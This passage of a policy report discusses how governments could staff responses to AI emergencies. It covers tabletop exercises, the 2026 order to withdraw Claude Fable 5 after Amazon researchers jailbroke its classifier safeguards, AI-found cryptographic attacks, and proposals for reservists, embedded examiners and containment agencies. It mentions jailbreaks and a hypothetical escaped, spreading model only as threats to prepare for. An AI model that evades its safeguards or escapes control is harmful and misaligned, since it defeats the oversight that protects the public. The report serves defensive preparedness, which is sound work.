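Some of the findings follow from how the organisers wrote the scenarios. RAND's players did not know who had attacked, so they wanted a better way to identify attackers. The European officials had to deal with a model they couldn't evaluate, so they asked for evaluators. Gaps in the players' own knowledge are more convincing evidence because the scenarios didn't create them. In RAND's exercise, people with experience of senior government jobs couldn't say which infrastructure to disconnect first.

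Exercises are much weaker evidence about conflicts of interest. In an exercise, a developer's executive can hand over logs without risking a lawsuit, and an engineer can recommend shutting down a model without losing money on her shares. The volunteers who gave advice about jars of coins at least had some real money at stake. RAND plans to repeat the rogue-agent scenario with changes, such as giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly, to see how much they help. It could also hire a briefer and secretly pay her more if the players delayed a shutdown. The sums would be small, but the organisers would learn whether officials noticed the conflict of interest.

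The people who pay for and host exercises may also want them to teach a particular lesson. Lawson (2026) argues in *The Day After 2* that such exercises often serve to persuade, by telling a frightening story to people who can change policy. He points to a 1996 RAND exercise about devastating Iranian cyberattacks on the United States and its allies. In the 2026 war with Iran, he writes, cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. One scenario that didn't come true is weak evidence against the method, because exercises aren't forecasts, but his point about motives is stronger. The Center for AI Policy campaigned for stricter AI laws, and its *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* quotes the group's director calling its discussions with public safety officials a "wake-up call". RAND's donors for the rogue-agent exercises included Jaan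 Tallinn, who has long warned about AI and was an early investor in Anthropic. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) lists 65 things a government might need to be able to do in an AI crisis and has assessors rate them against many scenarios, to avoid depending on one group's discussion of one scenario. So far the assessors have rated only 13, each at most twice, and the researchers do not put much weight on the results. In the most demanding loss-of-control scenarios, the assessors rated 12 of the 13 as necessary, with no substitute for any of them. They rated far fewer as necessary in biological scenarios. If the loss-of-control ratings are right, a government with most of the necessary capabilities could still fail because it lacks one.

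### Two pandemic exercises and what happened next

No real event has yet tested the findings of an AI exercise as clearly as COVID-19 tested those of the pandemic exercises held shortly before it. From January to August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises with other federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals. In the scenario, a new flu virus from China infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. Participants were confused about which federal agency was in charge, and they found that the country could not quickly make enough masks and other supplies. Both problems appeared in the real pandemic within months. The health department led the federal response at first, and in March 2020 the White House handed coordination to FEMA, the emergency management agency.

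Britain's Exercise Cygnus involved about 950 people from national government, the health service, local emergency planning groups and prisons over three days in October 2016. Most did their own jobs, which made it a more realistic test than a two-hour exercise in which analysts play cabinet members. The scenario began seven weeks into a severe flu pandemic. Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, later told the Covid inquiry that he was asked to approve clearing intensive care beds, knowing that patients would die, and refused. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and resources could not cope with a severe pandemic. They also doubted that care homes could take in large numbers of hospital patients, which became a serious problem in 2020.

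Cygnus started after the virus had already spread, so players did not have to work out how to stop it, and they did not practise mass testing or a lockdown. A much smaller British exercise earlier that year, Exercise Alice, had used a coronavirus and raised quarantine and contact tracing. Hallett's first report for the inquiry criticised the government for preparing mainly for flu. The two flu exercises correctly identified unclear leadership and scarce supplies as problems, which would matter in almost any pandemic. They were least useful where the real virus differed from the invented one. Similarly, AI exercises' warnings about missing contacts and thresholds are probably more reliable than their portrayal of how a rogue agent would behave.

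Cygnus also produced 22 recommendations. By June 2020 the government had completed only eight, partly because it had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

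## The AI emergencies of 2026

In 2026 the US government had to take advice about AI from people who had something to lose, unlike participants in an exercise, who lose no money by recommending a shutdown. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models after Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reported a weakness in one of them. In November and December, officials and cryptographers had to work out whether mathematics discovered by AI threatened the encryption that protects data online.

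### The order against Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only selected partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive work. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous.

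The dates and times below come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and from two reconstructions by journalists, Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
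| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers have got around Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic has switched off both models for all users |
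| 14 June | Anthropic's senior technical staff are in Washington for talks |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

### Amazon's warning

Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while stress-testing Fable 5, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, the government learned of it when Jassy mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, and the officials encouraged him to raise it with Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

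Bessent had led the response to Mythos because of the danger to banks, and companies trusted him, so the warning went to him, a well-connected politician, before it went to CAISI's testers. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) pointed out that he did not oversee AI testing. The warning reached the government quickly, but a smaller company with the same information might have struggled to reach a cabinet secretary.

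Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* put the potential total at about $33 billion. Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years, and Amazon said more than 100,000 of its cloud customers were running Claude models. A shutdown put some of this business at risk, so the warning went against Amazon's most obvious interest and was more credible than reassurance from Amazon would have been.

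But Amazon had also invested $50 billion in OpenAI on similar terms, so customers who left Anthropic might have moved to another company it had a stake in. Amazon would also suffer if attackers used Fable 5 against its cloud customers. It is hard to say which of these interests was strongest. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, which suggests that he wasn't asking for an order against one of them. Amazon said only that governments often ask large cloud companies about security risks and that it doesn't discuss those conversations.

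Amazon knew what its researchers had got the model to do. But as an investor in two competing developers, it was not the right company to judge whether that justified withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of potential users.

### Less than a day to assess the report

Officials had less than a day between Jassy's call and their demand to Anthropic. They needed to know whether Amazon's jailbreak gave an attacker anything that other models did not. They already knew, or could have known, that Fable 5's safeguards were imperfect. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Anthropic reported in its own documentation that AISI had found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

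Anthropic argued that it didn't, and later reported that eight other models, including a Chinese one, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Anthropic had strong incentives to reach this conclusion. It had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, thought the order could put investors off. But anyone with Amazon's report and access to the other models could repeat the test, which makes the claim much easier to check than a developer's assurance that no copies of its model are running elsewhere.

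But few outsiders had the report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, got it from Anthropic and believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she called the order hasty and misguided. She argued that the report described ordinary defensive work, that other models could do the same work, and that trying to block it would make Fable 5 less useful to people who protect computer systems.

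Moussouris was well qualified to judge. She had helped negotiate exemptions for defensive work in an international export-control agreement and had served on the Cyber Safety Review Board. She also sat on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so the department could presumably have asked her first. Instead she got the report from Anthropic, the company under investigation. There is no sign that she adjusted her views to suit Anthropic, but a company that picks its own reviewer can pick someone likely to agree with it.

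CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls on 15 June. The signatories knew from their own work what other models could do. But Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report, so the letter was weaker evidence about this jailbreak than readers might assume from the number of signatures.

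The government says it made its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member of Congress pressed him on whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. An unnamed US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear somebody had to deal with the problem (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

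Neither statement makes clear whether CAISI tested the jailbreak before the order or only during the talks that followed. In a letter on 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked which agencies, contractors or outside evaluators helped to prepare the technical evaluations, and who would decide whether to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

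The government may have formed some of its assessment before Amazon's report. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos than the government had approved, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. But Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. If both reports are right, officials disagreed about the model before Jassy called, and his warning strengthened the side that wanted controls.

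### Trump and Lutnick's decision

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 12 June at President Trump's direction, according to Axios. When the letter arrived, Amodei realised that it would force him to take the models offline and called Lutnick back, who said that was the goal.

The government had no law written for switching off a dangerous AI model, so it used export controls, which require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive technology abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might end up with military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

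The controls also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Kessler said that such a letter did not need the review by other departments that an export licence normally gets. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed these powers for publicly available AI systems.

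This shows that an American official can get a developer to shut down a model within hours, even without a law meant for the purpose. The letter worked because Anthropic complied and still controlled access to the model. The same letter would have done little about Friday's copies, which are on other companies' servers.

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously. A source close to the company replied that officials had given no details in their first call and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei had been hard to reach that day. Another official told Axios that the government did not consider other companies' models national security threats, because none had reached the level of Mythos.

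The people making the decisions also had interests of their own. Kahn recounts that Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought contract terms barring their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned whether the June order was really about national security.

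This history does not prove that the order was a punishment. Anthropic itself had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, so officials had good reason to worry when several companies reported that Fable 5's safeguards could fail. But federal ethics rules mainly cover money and wouldn't require an official to step aside because of a political quarrel with a company.

### Repairing and restoring the models

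Anthropic's engineers made the repairs, as BP's and CrowdStrike's had in earlier emergencies. Tom Brown, a co-founder of the company, went through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. CAISI's Chris Fall held technical meetings, and staff from the NSA, the Treasury and the White House's cyber and science offices joined the discussions.

According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic wanted to prove that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA said its changes were not good enough, and the company made further changes. This is some of the best evidence so far that government staff can challenge a developer about its own model. The people overseeing BP in Houston could not at first challenge the company in this way about its oil well. But the evidence about Anthropic comes from one unnamed official on the government's side.

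Anthropic, by contrast, reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have held both views, since strong safeguards may still have a gap. But if it thought the original safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why Anthropic had to withdraw the model while it repaired them. Both accounts come from parties to the dispute, and CAISI's own written findings would be much better evidence.

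The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, but also interrupts more harmless coding work. Moussouris had warned about this side effect. She also wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, a claim that now looks too pessimistic.

The officials in charge also disagreed. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, thought the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not moving urgently enough. One of Axios' sources said Washington had brought in far more agencies than one would expect for a single technical issue. Meanwhile, OpenAI was holding daily technical discussions with the government about its own new model, GPT-5.6. CAISI's small staff may have had to deal with both companies at once.

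On 26 June the Commerce Department let an approved list of organisations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on releases. The remaining controls ended four days later. By then Anthropic had several reasons to settle that were unrelated to who was right about the jailbreak. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) mentions the company's federal contracts and planned share sale, which an open fight with the administration could have derailed.

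Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for testing. This support would help CAISI prepare but also make it more dependent on the company it was testing. It would be safer for CAISI to have its own computing power for the most important tests.

Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The current proposal would score jailbreaks on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use and how easy they are to find. CNAS suggests similar criteria, but would have CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models before officials chose a response. If such a process had existed in June, officials could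 have tested Anthropic's main argument before sending the letter.

### Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography

Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. Governments are therefore moving to "post-quantum" systems. Several of NIST's standards for these systems depend on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

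In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks that the company's Mythos Preview model had found on a proposed post-quantum signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The model found the cipher attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked. Anthropic suggested that academics, governments and companies plan for a discovery that did affect real systems. By November, Anthropic had a result that directly concerned NIST's standards.

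| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November | Anthropic shares its lattice results with several cryptographers |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes the results, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group publishes an assessment |
| 3 December | NIST says it remains confident in its standards. The New York Times reports that the NSA has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research |
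| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic publish a joint statement |

The most prominent result is a new quantum algorithm for attacking certain problems about structured lattices, whose extra algebraic patterns make encryption more efficient. For a fixed number of structured components, each of size n, the number of steps in the attack grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n, which is far slower than exponential growth. If n doubles from 256 to 512, 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², while n raised to the power log n, with logarithms to base 2, rises only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

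Those figures leave out the multiplier in the exponent, which is enormous for the real standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. Older attacks need much less computation than that, and even those are far from practical. The standards also keep n at 256 and add components to increase security, so the slower growth in n does not apply to them directly. The group expected someone to improve the attack soon, but could not say whether the improvements would threaten real systems.

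### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

The Cryptography Incident Review Group describes itself as a group of cryptographers who review advances in code-breaking and help people deal with them. It advises on how to disclose a break, whom to tell and how to make systems more resilient. It has no official powers. No government appointed its 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity.

Seventeen members list only universities or public research institutes as their affiliations. The other four list IBM, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and two cryptography companies, QEDIT and Duality Technologies. None lists Anthropic or OpenAI. That is impressive independence for the AI field, though the group publishes only affiliations. Members of the EU's scientific panel have to declare their interests, which would also reveal any shares or consulting work.

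Some members had a professional stake in the answer. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM helped design the schemes behind both NIST standards the group discussed, and several others have spent much of their careers on lattices. They might have preferred to find the standards safe, but they were also among the people most likely to notice a mistake in the attack. The group's recommendations don't read like a defence of its members' work, since it urged NIST to prioritise standardising systems based on different mathematics, even if they were less efficient, and advised users to combine different kinds of encryption.

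The group relied on Anthropic for its evidence. The company chose which cryptographers to approach, what to show them and when. The cryptographers could check the attack themselves once they had the mathematics, but it was much harder to check Anthropic's statement that it had found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers. A failed search is reassuring only if it was thorough, so the group asked AI companies to disclose what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had put into each.

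These experts were still needed even with AI tools. Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins cryptographer who later joined the group, wrote in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that computer-checked proofs help, but people often have to check whether the formal statement means what it should. The group used AI models to improve the attack and estimate its cost. If those models came from the company whose results the group was checking, the assessment was slightly less independent than it seemed.

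On 3 December NIST announced in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. NIST had a reputational conflict of interest because it had chosen those standards. But the cryptographers had already concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards, and other specialists could check the published mathematics. Officials could therefore compare NIST's assessment with those of the cryptographers and the company.

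### Unpublished weaknesses and the NSA's request

The Financial Times reported that unpublished breakthroughs by OpenAI and Anthropic, which worried the NSA more than the lattice papers did, had prompted the agency's public warning about encryption that week, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

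The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency, according to the New York Times report that Faisal summarises. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, since the companies are responsible for their own security.

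In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two developers said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Here the companies found the problem, made the first assessment and controlled the research. The government could ask them to stop, but the decision seems to have stayed largely with them. Neither would want to fall behind the other by stopping, but both had reason to be careful, because they would get much of the blame if criminals used the discoveries. Their assurance about the public may well be right, but independent experts can't check it without seeing the findings.

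The NSA has the mathematicians to do so, but it has its own conflict of interest, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. It might therefore want to keep a weakness secret longer than is best for the people whose data depend on the system. VandeHei reported that the agency had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models, which would give it far more influence than the voluntary testing scheme in June's executive order suggests.

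An outside group could provide a check on both the companies and the agency. The Cryptography Incident Review Group would be an obvious choice, but its published assessment covers only the lattice results. Its members work at institutions in at least five countries, and any who aren't American citizens generally couldn't get a US clearance. The NSA could consult a smaller group of cleared Americans, but it would lose some of the best specialists.

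### How far the two cases apply to a runaway model

Neither episode involved an out-of-control model or caused mass harm. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off within five hours of receiving the order. The cryptographers were studying mathematics that stayed the same while they worked. Officials never had to find unknown copies of a model or predict what it would do next, which would be the hardest parts of Friday's incident. Both cases also mainly involved American companies dealing with their own government, so they offer little evidence of what Britain or the EU could do.

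Cryptography also has an unusually large community of independent experts. Academics have been trying to break one another's systems in public for decades, and they can usually do it from a written description. The 21 cryptographers didn't need Anthropic's model or its activity logs to check the new attack, but an outside expert investigating an escaped model would probably need both.

The cryptographers also had two weeks between receiving the lattice results and publishing their assessment. In June, officials had less than a day, and the security experts' letter came three days after the models went offline. If the cryptographers had received the results on a Friday afternoon and had to advise a minister that evening, they would probably have had to take Anthropic's word for much of it.

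## Proposed ways to staff a response

Most proposals for staffing a response to an AI emergency call for governments to choose experts and settle their pay, clearances and conflicts of interest in advance. Officials could then rely less on what the developer tells them in the first hours. Nearly all the detailed proposals are American. They differ mainly in where the experts would work the rest of the time, which affects how current their knowledge is and what other loyalties they have.

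### A larger permanent institute

Egan and colleagues want CAISI to become the federal government's lead agency for AI risks, with 100 permanent staff, and to advise other agencies on technical questions. A new working group, led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council, would write playbooks setting out which powers the government could use in each kind of crisis. The group would meet year-round, so its members would already know one another when an incident began.

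In the budget that CNAS (2025) attached to the proposal, 20 of the 100 staff are general AI scientists and ten are cyber experts. The rest include biology experts, lawyers and people who liaise with companies. The 30 AI and cyber specialists could cover six or seven desks day and night. That would be far better coverage than CAISI has now, but still thin for an incident that involves several companies.

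The case for a lead agency rests partly on past cyberattacks. In *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland*, Ihme, Boling and colleagues (2025) cite the attacks on SolarWinds (software), Colonial Pipeline (fuel) and Change Healthcare (medical payments) to argue that the country is less able to withstand such attacks without a lead agency. But CAISI has little experience of running emergencies, so it would make more sense as lead adviser than as lead agency for the whole response.

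LawAI objects that keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would cost too much, and that the companies building the newest models usually have the most current knowledge. Experts who spend years waiting for an emergency will fall behind, but CAISI's staff would be testing new models in the meantime. According to one official, they knew enough in June to tell Anthropic that its first changes to Fable 5 weren't good enough. Their knowledge stays current only while developers keep sharing models, so Egan and colleagues also want a plan for compulsory testing in case the voluntary arrangements fail.

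OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports stronger public institutions for testing models before release. This support is useful coming from a company that those institutions would examine, although a developer might prefer an agency that runs tests to one that can order shutdowns.

Public employees also face political pressure. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as tiny, with no permanent leader, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. More money wouldn't solve this, because scientists who reported to a president's aides might find it hard to contradict him if he wanted to play down an incident. Without published findings,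 outsiders couldn't tell whether he was doing so.

### A reserve corps

LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. A federal programme office would recruit experts from companies, universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, and get their security clearances in advance. It would train them together, perhaps twice a year, alongside AI conferences that many of them already attend. Reservists would keep their ordinary jobs until an agency asked the office for help. They would then serve as special government employees, with job protections like those of military reservists.

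The government would pay reservists at normal federal rates during service, unless Congress allowed more, and would encourage their employers to cover any gap between that and their usual salary. The cost of maintaining the corps could be fairly low. At the $190,000 salary that CNAS assumes for CAISI, ten days' training for 200 reservists would cost about $1.5 million a year in pay. Their first Top Secret clearances would cost at least another $1 million. These figures are illustrative, since LawAI doesn't propose a size for the corps, and they exclude the cost of the programme office.

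LawAI compares four possible hosts:

- The White House has prestige, but a new administration could drop the programme.
- The Energy Department has many scientists and long experience of working with outside researchers, though emergencies aren't its main job.
- Homeland Security has emergency powers and already runs a surge force, but some researchers at frontier developers told LawAI they would be less likely to join a programme there.
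- NIST has CAISI, which knows the subject but is already overstretched.

The recruitment problem probably matters most, because a corps that frontier researchers won't join would lack the very people it needs.

Special government employee status relaxes only some of the ethics rules, so a reservist could still be barred from working on an incident because of shares she owns. LawAI suggests information barriers and case-by-case waivers, prepared as far as possible in advance. A simpler rule would be never to call up reservists for an incident at their own employer. Officials would still get answers from the developer's staff, but they would have a reservist with them who could question those answers.

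A bigger weakness is that employers will want to keep their reservists during the crisis. If thieves took one developer's weights, every other developer would want its best security researchers to check its own systems immediately. A law can protect a reservist's job, but it is harder to stop her employer from making her feel indispensable. The corps could reduce the problem by recruiting many more people than it expected to need, including many from universities and research centres, which are less likely to face their own emergency. Former officials also warned LawAI that civilian reserves are prone to confusion over who is in charge, which is the main reason for the joint training.

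LawAI proposes smaller remedies that would help with or without a corps. Agencies would list the AI security experts they already employ and their clearances, which LawAI thinks they could finish within months. Congress would create a special hiring power for AI crises, which can take only a sentence or two in the annual defence bill. The State Department got up to 25 cyber posts this way. Agencies would accept one another's clearances more readily, run background checks in parallel and treat past drug use more consistently. They would also employ recruiters who can recognise a good AI researcher.

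### Retained contractors

An agency can also pay a company to keep experts available. In LawAI's "zero-hour" arrangement, the experts already have clearances and building passes, and bill the government only for the hours they work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) similarly agrees contracts for supplies and services before a disaster. Agencies could also add crisis clauses to ordinary contracts, so that contractors already working for the government could switch to emergency work. The EU's Cybersecurity Reserve applies much the same idea to conventional cyberattacks.

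A retainer contract would specify who can activate the team of contractors, how fast it must respond and which systems it may work on. But the contract can't give the team access to a developer's systems unless the developer agrees or a law requires it. The retainer would also need some regular classified work, because a contractor who goes more than 24 months without using classified access needs a new clearance.

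Contractors are easier to bring in than employees partly because the strictest ethics rules don't cover them, as with Moncef Slaoui's vaccine contract. An agency would have to write rules into the contract, such as a ban on working for the affected developer during the incident and for some time afterwards. Firms might refuse such terms, since developers may be more valuable clients than the government. A firm could also promise the same small team to several clients who would all need it at the same time. The government can pay extra for a guaranteed response time, but in fields with only two or three suppliers it may not get a good price.

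### Developers' staff on loan or under direction

For-profit companies can't lend staff to most federal agencies. LawAI suggests allowing them to lend AI security specialists, under a program modeled on a talent exchange that Congress approved for the Pentagon in 2016. Agencies would pick suitable companies and employees before a crisis and sign agreements for occasional work, sharing the cost with the employer. Congress could limit how long each assignment lasts, require agencies to report it, and bar these employees from making policy.

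Because secondees return to their firms, they may hesitate to recommend something that would hurt their future colleagues, and they will go back knowing how the government investigates. Senator Chuck Grassley has launched a review of privately employed people serving in federal roles. LawAI replies that emergency secondments are short and involve technical work, which leaves less room for lasting influence. This is a good answer for someone who repairs a hospital network, but a much weaker one for someone asked how dangerous her employer's model is, because the employer's revenue depends on that technical judgment.

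Secondments are therefore more useful before an incident. A researcher who spends six months at CAISI can teach its staff what a developer's logs look like, and she will go back knowing which official to call.

During an incident, officials could leave the engineers at the company and direct their work, as the US government did with BP, and the company would pay. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA also leave the technical work to the developer, but they don't put an official in charge. Directing engineers works only if they can speak freely. Egan and colleagues support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a 2025 bill that would protect employees who report a company's failure to respond to a serious danger. An engineer who thinks her managers are leaving something out of a briefing would need that protection from the start of the response.

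### Staff of rival developers

Engineers at rival companies have the most current general knowledge outside the affected company. To call on them, a government would need a list of named people with signed confidentiality agreements, an official who could summon them, and rules about what they could see. LawAI expects disputes between companies and the government over when one firm's employees may look at another's intellectual property. Even a researcher who keeps a promise not to pass on trade secrets would remember a training method she had read about in a competitor's files.

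Antitrust law is probably a smaller obstacle than companies sometimes suggest. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to violate antitrust law. The risk grows if rivals agree to cut off a customer or delay a product. The Defense Production Act partly addresses this by letting companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and giving them a defence against antitrust claims. FEMA used this power for medical supplies in 2020, but the agreement took effect only in August, months after the worst shortages began, so an AI agreement would have to be in place before the emergency.

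The AI Action Plan proposes an information-sharing centre for critical infrastructure, and Egan and colleagues would include AI companies in it. A 2015 law gave legal protection, including in antitrust cases, to information that companies shared with Homeland Security, but the law lapsed for a time in autumn 2025.

Officials can avoid much of the trade-secret problem by asking rival companies about their own systems. After a model is stolen, a rival can search its network for the same intruder without seeing anything that belongs to the victim. It can also describe what its own model could do without safeguards, which gives officials a rough idea of what the stolen model could do.

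### Independent evaluators and academics

Evaluators such as METR have fewer financial ties to a developer's success than its staff do, but they usually can't see inside the company. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) says that outside researchers typically arrive only after something has gone wrong. It proposes placing independent examiners inside developers, modeled on bank supervisors, nuclear inspectors and the Pentagon staff who work in weapons factories.

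After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stationed at least two of its own inspectors at every nuclear plant. An examiner stationed at an AI developer in the same way would already know the model, the logging system and the staff when an incident began, so she could start work within minutes.

An evaluator posted inside an AI company might come to see things the company's way after two years in its offices. Regular rotation would help, and so would paying evaluators from a source the company doesn't control. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its costs through fees on the companies it regulates, and a levy on AI developers could fund evaluators in a similar way. However, there are so few evaluators that permanent posts inside several companies could occupy most of them and leave hardly anyone to give a second opinion.

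Academics are better suited to a panel that officials can consult by phone. They could help interpret results an examiner has already obtained, provided someone has decided beforehand what the examiner may send them.

### A link agreed in advance

A developer, an independent evaluator, the responsible officials and an oversight body could sign an agreement in advance that covers the first 72 hours of an incident, so that they do not lose time negotiating with one another on the first night.

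On the first day the developer would save its logs, record which version of the model was involved and, if possible, suspend access to it. It would send the evidence to the evaluator through a secure channel that both had already tested. The evaluator would try to reproduce the behaviour and report its observations separately from its inferences, with its confidence in each explanation and any disagreement among its staff. Officials would then decide whether to restrict the model, warn other developers or contact a foreign government, and would record who decided and why. By the third day they would also have to make a public statement that left out details that could help someone repeat the incident. The oversight body would review the record later.

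The agreement would separate the people who diagnose the problem from those who decide how much disruption to accept. Each side would pay its own staff. Ideally, the government would also pay the evaluator, so that the evaluator didn't depend on the company for its fee.

Involving four parties can slow the response. If everyone had to wait for the evaluator's report before acting, the model could spread, so the developer would need permission to contain the problem immediately and explain its actions afterwards. The process also starts only when the developer admits that something has happened. Clear thresholds would make it harder for the developer to delay, and a victim like Hugging Face should also be able to start the process.

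The US government has so far worked less openly. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported in August that the government was developing secret safety measures with companies, which were pitching ideas partly to protect their federal contracts. Lawmakers called the strategy "ad-hoc". Some secrecy is reasonable, since an attacker could exploit a published response plan, but Congress could still check privately that a plan exists and includes someone independent.

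Lawfare and Egan et al. both propose an AI Security Review Board with full-time members, which could review incidents afterwards. Egan et al. would give the board power to demand documents and offer companies some protection from liability in return for cooperating.

### An agency that contains the incident itself

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) gives the government a larger operational role than the other proposals do. Under its scheme of 24-hour notices, a government agency would carry out emergency containment or coordinate the companies and agencies that do. Developers could telephone the agency at any hour.

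Ortega supports the idea with examples from other dangerous industries. On 11 September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration closed American airspace within about an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. But it already employed the air traffic controllers who could carry out the order, whereas no AI agency has similar control over the servers where models run. An agency could coordinate cloud companies and electricity grids, as Ortega also suggests, but it would need a large staff to take technical steps itself, and Ortega doesn't explain where that staff would come from.

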